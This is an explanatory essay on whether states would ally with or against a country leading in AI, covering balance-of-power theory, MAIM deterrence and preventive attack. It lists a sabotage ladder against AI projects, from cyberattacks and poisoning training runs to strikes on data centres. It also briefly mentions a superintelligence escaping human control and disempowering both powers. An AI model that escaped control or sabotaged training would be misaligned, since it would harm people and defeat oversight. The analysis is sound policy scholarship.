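# Alliances around a state that leads in AI: would others join it or oppose it?

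## The question and the terms it needs

Very few countries can build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which has made AI a matter of alliance politics. Companies in the United States build the strongest models, companies in China build the next strongest, and most other governments depend on one or the other. If one state pulled further ahead, perhaps so far that no rival could catch it, the others would have to decide whether to side with it or against it. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how states respond when one grows much stronger than the rest. Writers on AI strategy have taken up the same argument, usually with the United States as the leader, though most of the reasoning would also apply to China or any other state.

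A state that leads in AI chooses whether to share its AI with partners or withhold it. Every other state chooses whether to oppose the leader, join it, or cooperate while keeping a way out. Each side has to guess what the other will do. A leader that expects resistance has a reason to withhold its technology, and a partner that expects to lose access has a reason to build its own or find another supplier, so either guess can help make itself true.

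"Sharing" AI can mean several things. A leader can let foreigners use a model that runs on its own servers, and can end that access within hours. It can sell chips, which stay in the partner's data centre even if relations break down. Or it can hand over a model's trained parameters, which it cannot take back. A government that says it has access to American AI may therefore have only a subscription, or it may hold the chips or the parameters itself.

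### Who leads in December 2026

The United States leads in AI and China is second. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of AI capability since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could be as much as nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both kinds of figure can be right, since a few points on a test may take months to make up. The American lead in compute, the chips and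 data centres used to train and run AI, looks larger. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 percent.

Foreign ministries follow these rankings because the newest models have direct uses in security. ChinaTechNews.com's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. A government with early access can therefore repair its networks before an attacker uses a similar tool against them. The US government decides which allies get that access, and in June 2026 it blocked foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). The Chinese government is also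 tightening its control over AI. Li's *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026) describes governments that want to influence when companies release frontier models, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted.

A state without access to the best models can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have been about four months behind the closed ones on Epoch AI's index. But this fallback may be weakest where governments want it most. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its maker was about to release with open weights, was significantly below the leading models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

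Treating the leading state as the owner of the technology is a simplification. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal points out that companies could also cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. In China, the interests of companies and the state do not always coincide either, but the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy. A government that relies on American AI therefore has to trust a few firms as well as the US administration.

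### The ways a state can respond

Balancing means acting to check a powerful or threatening state. In *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2024) distinguishes internal from external balancing. Internal balancing means building up one's own strength, as the United States did in the Cold War when it invested in nuclear weapons and advanced technology to offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe. External balancing works mainly through alliances. Britain, for example, backed successive coalitions against whichever power threatened to dominate the European continent, from Habsburg Spain to Nazi Germany. In AI, a government that builds its own data centres to avoid depending on a state it distrusts is balancing internally. If several governments pool their chips and researchers for the same reason, they are balancing externally.

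The words "powerful or threatening" in that definition combine the two sides of an old disagreement. Kenneth Waltz, who developed the modern version of balance-of-power theory, held that states respond to power. Stephen Walt, who revised the theory in the 1980s, held that they respond to threat, which depends on another state's total power, its distance, its capacity to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. On Walt's account, a moderately strong state can alarm its neighbours more than a much stronger one across an ocean.

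Bandwagoning means siding with the state that poses the danger, for safety or for gain. Mussolini's Italy did this in June 1940, when it joined Germany's war against France for a share of the spoils.

Buck-passing means leaving the burden of balancing to other states. The Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Nazi Germany can be read as buck-passing, because it left France and Britain to face Hitler, or as bandwagoning, because Stalin came to terms with the most dangerous state in Europe to turn its attack elsewhere. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, uses the case to show that the two can be virtually indistinguishable when a state aims to divert an attack.

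Hedging means cooperating with a powerful state while keeping alternatives in case it turns hostile or unreliable. In 2026, European members of NATO pressed the United States for access to its most capable models and kept building their own defence AI.

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state is far stronger than any other. The usual example is the United States after the Soviet collapse. A lead in AI is narrower. McCallion counts the United States, China and Russia as great powers today, and Segal calls the AI world "bipolar". Findings about how states behaved under unipolarity apply to an AI leader only if its lead in AI brings a comparable lead in everything else.

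Some writers expect the state that leads in AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all other states and keep that position. No state has ever had one, but a government would if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear forces before any of them could fire. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who think such an advantage possible. They expect AI systems to do most of the work of AI research at some point, so that progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers. The state with the best AI would then also improve fastest, and even a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would use its superior AI to develop weapons and defences, including cyberattacks that cripple an enemy's power to retaliate and missile shields that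 undo nuclear deterrence. With these it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stop their AI programmes for good.

Each of these steps is open to dispute. The argument holds only if the leader keeps control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. One of the three schools that Amadori and colleagues describe expects humanity to lose that control, probably with fatal results. Another expects AI to take over much human labour without ever giving one state the means to prevail over all others. These disagreements matter for alliances because coalitions form slowly. McCallion credits balancing with stopping every bid for universal empire so far, but those coalitions had years, sometimes decades, to form, lose battles and form again. If a lead in AI could become decisive within months, other states would have to combine before they knew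 whether the danger was real. If AI spreads through economies more gradually, they can wait to see how the leader behaves.

### Why joining the leader is not always bandwagoning

Suppose three governments sign the same agreement with the United States to buy American chips, run American models and keep Chinese equipment out of their data centres. The first fears China and is balancing against it with American help. The second fears the United States and what might happen to a state that stayed outside the arrangement, so it is bandwagoning. The third fears neither power and wants cheap models and investment. Someone who only counted the signatures would know that the United States had gained three partners, but not why.

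The scholarly vocabulary makes this worse, because leading scholars have used the same word for different things, a confusion Schweller traces. When Waltz brought "bandwagoning" into alliance theory in 1979, he meant joining the stronger coalition, and by "balancing" he meant joining the weaker one. By that usage, all three governments bandwagon if the American side is the stronger. Walt kept the words but defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger. By his definition, only the government that fears the United States bandwagons, and the one that fears China becomes a balancer even though its conduct hasn't changed.

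Walt examined states that faced a significant external threat and found that they balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. Schweller's main complaint is that this choice of cases settled much of the result in advance, since many states join a stronger side for gain, without being threatened. A government that wants cheap models is a state of this kind, and it hardly appears in Walt's scheme. Schweller also thinks that Walt's definition of bandwagoning comes close to capitulation and misses what people ordinarily mean by the word. Both criticisms seem fair, and they bear directly on AI because most governments that buy American or Chinese systems today face no threat of attack from the seller.

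Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, restrict the word "bandwagoning" for this reason. They studied five centuries of coalitions and found that states allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger groups, than they allied against it. Many states that joined a naval leader wanted protection against a neighbor's army, so Levy and Thompson write of alliances "with the leading sea power", which leaves the motive open. For AI, "alignment with the leader" also leaves the motive open, so it covers all three governments in the example. "Bandwagoning" can then keep its narrow sense of siding with the state one has reason to fear.

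The same rule applies to China. A neighbour that adopts Chinese AI because it fears Chinese pressure is bandwagoning, while a distant state that adopts it to escape dependence on the United States may be balancing or hedging. Motin, in *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, finds that bandwagoning in the strict sense, with China or with Russia, has been rare in contemporary Asia and Europe. States could still have cooperated a good deal with both countries for other reasons.

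Motives are hard to observe, but they lead to different conduct later. A government that joined the United States out of fear of China should loosen its ties if China becomes less threatening, and should reconsider if the United States begins to look like the greater danger. One that joined out of fear of the United States will stay until American power fades. Those that joined for chips and investment will leave when somebody makes a better offer. The leader benefits from knowing its partners' motives, because threats may keep those that joined out of fear of it but drive the others away. Schweller also describes a hard test for the opposite view, that states balance. The test is whether a state that nobody directly threatens still chooses to balance, to protect its long-term security. The United States does not directly threaten most of its partners, so if they began to build serious counterweights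 to American AI, it would be strong evidence for balancing.

### Where the answers diverge

There are four views of what would happen if one state led in AI. Balance-of-power theorists expect other states to combine against the leader, as European states did against Napoleon. Their critics expect partners to side with the leader, because it protects them from a nearer danger or has more to offer than any other state. Writers on middle powers, the influential states that cannot match the United States or China in AI alone, expect them to bargain for access and keep a second option. The fourth view is that the leader would decide. It might want allies for their chips, money and support, or it might come to think it doesn't need them.

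These camps disagree about the historical record, because coalitions have often formed against the strongest state on the European continent but much less often against the leading sea power. They also disagree about the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and both its allies and its rivals had to decide how to respond. Another dispute is whether a state with an overwhelming lead could credibly promise not to dominate the others. Each camp can find some support in how American partners behaved in 2025 and 2026, as the United States offered access to its AI and then withdrew it.

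## The view that other states will combine against the leader

The expectation that states will combine against a leader comes from structural realism, a school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by how power is divided among them. Its first premise is that no authority stands above states, so an invaded state cannot count on anyone to rescue it and each must see to its own survival. A state cannot be sure what others want, and even if it reads a neighbour's intentions correctly today, a different government may be in power there in ten years. Armies and industries change more slowly than intentions, so a careful government plans around what others could do to it. When one state grows far stronger than the rest, the others have reason to worry whatever its leaders promise. Structural realists therefore expect them to arm or ally until it can no longer dominate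 them.

This argument applies whatever the leader's character. If either the United States or China leads in AI, the other should worry. In principle, an American lead should also worry France and Japan, even though they are allies of the United States.

### Waltz, Layne and Mearsheimer

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz assumed only that states want to survive. He compared the balance of power to a market price, which many sellers produce together although none of them sets it. A state that cares only about its own safety still helps to check the strongest state when it arms and looks for allies. He argued that weaker states, if free to choose, join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. In 2000, with no coalition against the United States in sight, Waltz still expected a balance to return but admitted that he could not say when. Because the theory doesn't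 predict timing, it is hard to refute and of limited use to a government that has to decide this year whose chips to buy.

In "The Unipolar Illusion" (1993), Christopher Layne argued that American predominance after the Soviet collapse would end between 2000 and 2010. Economies grow at different rates, so he expected some states to gain on the leader in any case. He also expected the leader's predominance to push states with enough wealth and population to become great powers, since they would not want to depend on the leader's goodwill. Layne saw this pattern in the responses to France under Louis XIV and to Victorian Britain, and expected Japan and Germany to repeat it. Neither country did so, and no coalition against the United States formed in those years.

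John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because the strongest state in a region is the safest. Waltz thought that a state which grabs too much power defeats itself, because others then unite against it, but Mearsheimer thinks such states often succeed because those they threaten are slow to combine. He holds that no state can dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily conquer across oceans. He makes an exception for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation. Writers who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage are describing something very close to that exception.

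### A window that closes

In all three theories, states have plenty of time to respond. Layne allowed Japan and Germany most of two decades to become great powers. If a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, a rival that waits that long will no longer be able to catch up or resist.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI, and predicts a race between superpowers with heavy state backing. The race ends with one superpower dominating the rest, with people losing control of the AI, or with war. In the last case, the states that are behind conclude that they will eventually lose everything if they do nothing, whereas a violent strike might still disable the leader's programme. The paper predicts war only if AI research turns out to be highly predictable or highly visible to opponents. Openness, a standard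 remedy for mistrust between rivals, could therefore make war more likely, because a rival with a clear view of the leader's progress would also know when to strike.

Scholars call an attack preventive when a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war before. Such fear can lead to war even if it is mistaken. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it quite possible that AI will never bring a decisive advantage, since a state would first have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. They still worry that foreign governments will see American AI as a threat to their countries' survival and act on that belief.

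How quickly the window closes depends on how fast AI advances. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal speed, the American lead of roughly eight months would equal almost seven years of ordinary progress. That is a serious gap in military technology, though it is far from clear that it would be enough to defeat a nuclear arsenal.

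Much of this literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first state to build it would win outright. They think of AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state whose AI was many levels beyond today's might well defeat any opponent that still had today's systems, but its opponents will have advanced too, and the same AI may give no decisive advantage over a state only slightly behind. Rivals therefore have good reason to keep up, and a rival confident of keeping up has no need to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless expect that states in a race would consider both sabotage and military strikes, because the prospect of being left behind would alarm them.

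### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid to control superintelligence alone, its rivals will sabotage the project. Every government can foresee this, so none should make the bid.

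Sabotage works by denying a state what it wants, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening to destroy an attacker after it has got what it wanted. Frontier AI is an attractive target for sabotage because so much of its compute sits in a small number of large sites that depend on the electricity grid. A saboteur also doesn't have to destroy anything. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own model for the military work that a decisive advantage would require.

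Delaney, who uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, sets out the possible attacks in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Physical sabotage that nobody can trace, for example by hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
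5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
6. Nuclear detonations at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

These actions become much less likely as they escalate. States routinely carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a missile strike on a rival's civilian data centre would be unprecedented between nuclear powers.

Supporters expect deterrence to hold partly because China would probably start at the bottom of the ladder, so the United States would learn China's limits while both could still negotiate. The stakes are also unequal. China would be defending its survival as a great power, while the American public doesn't consider world domination a priority and would very much like to avoid a nuclear war. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make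 it easier for an American president to agree to a mutual slowdown. China might want to stop an American project even if it trusted the owners, because a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both countries.

Delaney reduces the theory to three claims and puts a probability on each. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 percent). The second, which assumes the first, is that China will attack and set American AI back by at least six months (about 60 percent). The third, which assumes both, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). Multiplying these (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. Delaney does not draw this out, but the same figures also imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China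 attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That dangerous failure is not much less likely than the success.

These are one researcher's guesses, and the likelihood of each claim depends on the others. A Chinese government that expected fierce retaliation would be less likely to attack, and an American government that expected to give way might not race, or at least not visibly. But the calculation shows that the theory requires every step to hold, so even someone who thinks each step is more likely than not would conclude that the deterrent will probably not work as described.

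### Would a rival see the moment, and would it dare?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event, an AI project becomes dangerous by degrees, through slightly larger training runs and slightly more automation of research. The leader can keep each step small enough that none seems worth a war. Defenders of MAIM reply that vague limits can deter too. NATO countries have not announced exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if they never shot any down. The comparison is limited because a radar operator can see a jet, while an outsider may not be able to tell a training run that improves a commercial chatbot from one that will automate AI research.

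*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, dismisses the threat to attack a rival's AI projects as not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it altogether. The objection about the number of targets is strong against missile strikes but weaker against less escalatory attacks, since a cyberattack on one important training run doesn't require hitting hundreds of sites.

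China may not be looking for the threshold. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could notice the danger too late. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI policy as it guides Silicon Valley. So far China has mostly responded to the American lead by building its own models, which is internal balancing, and by talking with the United States. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks.

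*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette et al., 2025), also from RAND, makes the most sustained case against expecting an attack. It identifies the conditions that push states towards preventive military action, applies them to three scenarios involving AGI, and concludes that war is unlikely. According to the long extracts in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), it considers four factors: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

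An attack is likely only if the leaders of a state that is behind hold three beliefs at once. They must believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good. They must think force could stop this without setting off the general war they fear. And they must expect the rival to attack or bully them once it is stronger. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and no longer has this reason to attack.

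Rendall and colleagues raise similar doubts. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a programme, and the two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If the two countries were already fighting over the island, attacks on data centres would seem less extreme.

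Burdette and colleagues also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This complicates the view that other states will combine against the leader out of fear, since the leader may be the one that attacks. This may be because a state that already has AGI knows its value and can see a rival getting close, while a state that has never had it can only guess at its value.

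American analysts have begun to consider such strikes. CNAS recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its report also warns that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable", so a president prepared to order a strike might never know when to do it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting attacks on Chinese data centres and notes that many critics called the idea reckless.

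Defenders and critics of MAIM disagree about how to design data centres. Defenders argue that if mutual sabotage is to keep the peace, governments should put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and shouldn't make them too secure. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, so that an attack would achieve little and nobody is tempted to try. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a whole strategy on such resilience. Hardening seems safer against a nervous rival with a few missiles, but it does nothing to calm a rival that thinks the project itself will end its independence. It also removes the easier, less escalatory forms of sabotage.

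Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict and the RAND group at the low extreme. The two estimates differ partly because Hendrycks and his co-authors count cyberattacks and covert sabotage, while RAND mainly assesses military force. One could consistently expect many cyberattacks and no missile strikes. The remaining disagreement is about what leaders will come to believe, and RAND's low estimate looks least secure on this point because some leaders no longer treat advanced AI as science fiction. In September 2026 President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Clark sees a problem for anyone who advises governments: the better politicians understand how powerful AI might become, the more tempting a preventive attack may look to them.

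### Who would pay for stopping the leader

MAIM needs only one determined rival, so it could work without a coalition. The problem with a coalition is that states prefer to let others do the fighting. Suppose five states would each gain 10 if somebody checked the leader, but the state that acted would lose 12 in the process. Together they would be 38 better off. However, the state that acted would end up 2 worse off, while each of the others would gain the full 10, so each does best if another acts. Mearsheimer regards this buck-passing as the favourite strategy of threatened states, and it is his main reason for thinking that aggressors often succeed.

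States are unusually tempted to pass the buck, leaving others to confront the leader, when the contest is over AI. A state that sabotages the leading project risks retaliation, perhaps nuclear, while every other state that fears the leader benefits without taking that risk. After 1939, Britain and the Soviet Union had time to recover from their buck-passing, but states facing a fast-moving AI leader might not.

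Waltz's partial answer was that in a world of two great powers, neither can pass the buck, because no third state is strong enough to take it. That describes China's position fairly well, because if China does not check an American lead in AI, nobody else will. Russia might share the burden, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attempt sabotage, since it has no other way to compete in AI. But China and Russia might also each wait for the other to act. The weaker a state is, the less its contribution matters and the more easily it can leave the job to China.

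### Why allies are the hard case

Structural realism plausibly predicts that a rival like China will oppose an American lead in AI. China has reason to fear that lead and the means to resist it, and it has no American protection to lose. Whether it resists by building its own AI, spying or sabotage depends on how much time it thinks it has.

The same theory implies that American allies should worry too, because American intentions can change, as any state's can. AI might give them a new reason to worry. Mearsheimer argues that distant states can live with American power because an ocean makes conquest difficult, but an ocean doesn't protect a country against cyberattacks or against a supplier switching off the models that its banks and hospitals run on. On this reasoning, a French government should fear an American superintelligence more than it ever feared the American army.

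But allies have few ways to act on that fear. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have a slim chance of winning a race to superintelligence and little ability to make a superpower stop. It calls their obvious remaining choice the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power sides with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The bet succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war in the meantime. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the patron later violated its sovereignty. The paper intends this as a warning, but it also implies that states which fully understand the danger may side with the leader anyway because they see no better option.

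The same group proposes a coalition instead. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to stop anyone from building it, without counting on the superpowers to cooperate at first. This would be external balancing against whichever state was ahead, the United States or China. It is a recommendation, though, and the group's forecast helps explain why such a coalition might not form by itself. A government that joined early would immediately risk its access to American models, and possibly American military protection. It would gain only if enough others followed before the race was over.

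Allies also risk attack by the leader's enemies. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A partner that hosts American compute may become a target for others trying to hold the United States back. That gives it a reason to avoid close ties with the United States, but it could equally conclude that it needs more American air defence.

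Layne's forecast was wrong about Japan and Germany, which were rich, capable and already allied to the leader. Someone who applies the theory to AI has to explain why such states would behave differently this time. The best available answer is that a lead in AI could become permanent, unlike American predominance in the 1990s. This would lead an allied government to oppose the leader only if the government believed early that the lead would be permanent, while it still had its own compute, suppliers and partners to resist with.

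## The view that partners will side with the leader

Japan and Germany, which Layne expected to become rivals of the United States, stayed allied to it. There are three explanations for this, and each could apply again if one state pulls ahead in AI. An ally may fear some other state more than it fears the leader, expect to profit from the leader's success, or resent the leader's power but think that resistance would fail.

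### Fear of another state

Walt's balance-of-threat theory explains states' loyalty to the leader by their fear of another state. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* (2002), Walt found some signs of resistance to the United States after ten years of American predominance. The French foreign minister complained about a "hyperpower", Russia and China signed a friendship treaty, and the European Union began planning a defence force. But no important ally had broken with the United States. Its main adversaries were Cuba, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and North Korea, whose combined economies were about 2 percent the size of the American one. Such weak opposition would be very odd if states responded to power alone.

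Walt's four components of threat are total power, nearness, offensive capability and apparent intentions. Offensive capability means tools for attacking other countries or upsetting their politics, such as mobile long-range forces or a contagious ideology. In 2002 the United States had enormous power, but it lay behind two oceans and no major power seemed to expect an American invasion. Walt's one reservation was about offensive capability, because other governments worried about the American ability to strike almost anywhere.

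The same four components apply to the United States and China, the two states that lead in AI today. The United States looks like the greater danger to every other country on total power, because it spends roughly three times as much as China on its armed forces and has far more compute. Any reason for Japan, India or Germany to side with it has to come from the other three components.

To Japan, China looks more threatening than the United States in its proximity, offensive power and intentions. China is just across the East China Sea, its missiles can reach every Japanese city, and it claims islands that Japan administers. The United States keeps more than 50,000 troops in Japan, but they are there to defend the country, and Walt expects forces in that role to reassure an ally.

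India also has more to fear from China than from the United States. China and India share a long, disputed border, where a clash in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers, and China is the main arms supplier to Pakistan. The United States could strike India from aircraft carriers, but it has no army on India's border, as China does. But India has more reason than Japan to doubt American intentions, because the United States has also armed Pakistan and in 2025 put 50 percent tariffs on many Indian goods. Under Walt's theory, India should lean towards the United States without committing itself, which is roughly what it has done.

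Germany is the hardest case because the United States and China are both far away, and the neighbour that Germans fear is Russia. China's army cannot reach Germany, while American forces are already stationed there to protect it. Both countries have given Germany reason to worry about their intentions. China's trade has helped Russia withstand sanctions, and in January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark by force. Walt wrote in 2002 that a rising China would pose little direct threat to Europe and that Europeans might come to see it as an attractive partner. Under his theory, Germany has a strong reason to side with the United States only while American power helps to hold off Russia.

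If Walt is right, other states' responses depend heavily on which state leads, whereas structural realists expect any leader to provoke opposition. If China had a lead in AI as large as the American one, Japan and India would have much more reason to ally against it than they have to ally against the United States. China's most likely partners would be far from its borders, for instance in Africa or Latin America, where countries could use Chinese AI without having a Chinese army nearby.

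The theory's weakness, which Walt concedes, is that nobody has found a valid way to combine its four components. When they conflict, as they do for Germany, the theory gives no clear prediction. Someone who already knows what Germany did could probably find a component to explain it.

Fear of abandonment also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Kupchan, who expected Americans to lose interest in leading the world, notes that European governments stepped up work on a common defence after the Kosovo war of 1999. They had seen how reluctantly the United States fought and wanted to be able to manage without it. This could easily look like balancing against American power. A European government that builds its own AI today may likewise fear American withdrawal more than American dominance.

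### A share of the gains

Schweller faults Walt for looking only at states under threat. He thinks states balance to keep what they have, but join a likely winner to get something they want. Balancing takes a lot of resources, so most states would rather avoid it, while joining usually takes few. Schweller therefore expects joining to be more common than Walt found.

To predict which states will do it, Schweller compares two quantities. One, *x*, is the cost a state would pay to gain more of what it values. The other, *y*, is the cost it would pay to defend what it has. The difference, *x* − *y*, gives the state's place on a line:

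- "Lions", at the negative end, are satisfied great powers that will pay heavily to defend the existing order.
- "Lambs" will pay little for either purpose, and tend to give in or keep out of the way.
- "Jackals" want more than they have and follow a stronger state to get it.
- "Wolves", at the positive end, will take great risks to expand.

The scheme fits AI fairly well. A country that has no AI industry to protect and strongly wants data centres has a low *y* and a higher *x*, so it should join whichever leader offers more. A country with valuable technology companies has more to defend and may worry about what the leader will do to them.

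Leaders have often bought support with money or territory. In 1670 Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and some territory for joining an attack on the Dutch. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of smaller German states, and they joined him willingly. Membership in an international body can also be a reward. Turkey wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War, but it declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 because the Allies would otherwise have excluded it from the conference that founded the United Nations. A group of states that set the rules for frontier AI could put similar pressure on outsiders.

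Success by itself also attracts followers. Schweller describes this as positive feedback, because each state that joins makes the leader look more like the winner. Germany's victories in May 1940 drew Japan towards the Axis, under the slogan "Don't miss the bus". Schweller also thinks that Sputnik, the first satellite, won the Soviet Union more adherents than its military pressure could have. A spectacular advance in AI might impress foreign governments in the same way, even if it had no immediate military use.

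A state that leads in AI could reward many partners at once, because letting another country use its models takes little from anyone. By contrast, Napoleon could enlarge Bavaria only by taking land from somebody else. Chips and electricity are scarcer than access to models, so partners would still compete for them.

Schweller's examples show that states sometimes join for profit, but not how often. They also show that profit does little to hold an alliance together. Schweller credits the coalition that finally defeated France more to Napoleon, who kept attacking his own allies and neutral states, than to British diplomacy. Partners that are forced to join are even less reliable and tend to leave at the first opportunity.

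### When resistance looks hopeless

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argues that American predominance was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 2002) explains why other states had not combined against the United States. To make such balancing as likely as possible in its analysis, the paper assumes that only the distribution of power has changed since the eighteenth century, and so ignores nuclear weapons, democracy and trade.

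He finds that coalitions are hard to form even under those conditions. States would rather leave the work to others, as Mearsheimer also says, and they care more about their own neighbourhood than about the world. In May 1811, after fifteen years of war and five failed coalitions, Russia was still working with France against Britain, partly because Britain opposed Russian designs on the Ottoman Empire. Finally, members of an alliance give up some freedom of action, and a stronger opponent requires a tighter alliance.

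Wohlforth concludes that once a leader is strong enough, the other powers would lose more than they gain by forming a coalition against it. Beyond that threshold, further growth in the leader's strength discourages opposition even more. The threshold is lower for a leader separated from the other powers by an ocean, as the United States is, because those powers are close together and worry about each other. If one of them arms itself against the United States, its neighbours are likely to react before the Americans need to.

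In 2002 Wohlforth thought the United States was well past the threshold. It spent only 3 to 4 percent of its economic output on its military, yet it accounted for 55 percent of the military spending of the world's seven most powerful states and 80 percent of their military research and development. It also produced 43 percent of their economic output. Its strength in every field mattered because, if a leader is strong in only one, other states will try to make their own strengths count for more. This limits how far the theory applies to AI, since a state that leads only in AI still has to deal with others that control vital supplies, and may not be past the threshold.

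*The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) combines Wohlforth's view with the older expectation that states will balance against a leader. At first, a state becomes safer as it grows stronger, because it can attract allies and deter rivals. Beyond a certain point, allies begin to fear its control more than the enemies it protects them from. Some then leave, and more power makes the state less safe. If it keeps growing, eventually no coalition can defeat it and the others give in. On this account, an American ally could welcome a modest lead in AI, oppose a larger one and submit to an overwhelming one. Fiammenghi adds that balancing can also fail because the leader rises too quickly for opponents to organise, so fast progress in AI might get a leader through the dangerous middle stage.

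### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose four states each have a strength of 15. Each must either oppose the leader or join it, and the stronger side wins. A state that joins the leader takes 15 from the opposition and adds 15 to the leader's side.

| Leader's own strength | Opponents needed to win | Opposition against leader's side, with that many | With one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 45 against 40: leader loses | 30 against 55: leader wins |
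| 50 | 4 | 60 against 50: leader loses | 45 against 65: leader wins |
| 65 | Four are not enough | 60 against 65 with all four: leader wins | 45 against 80 with three: leader wins |

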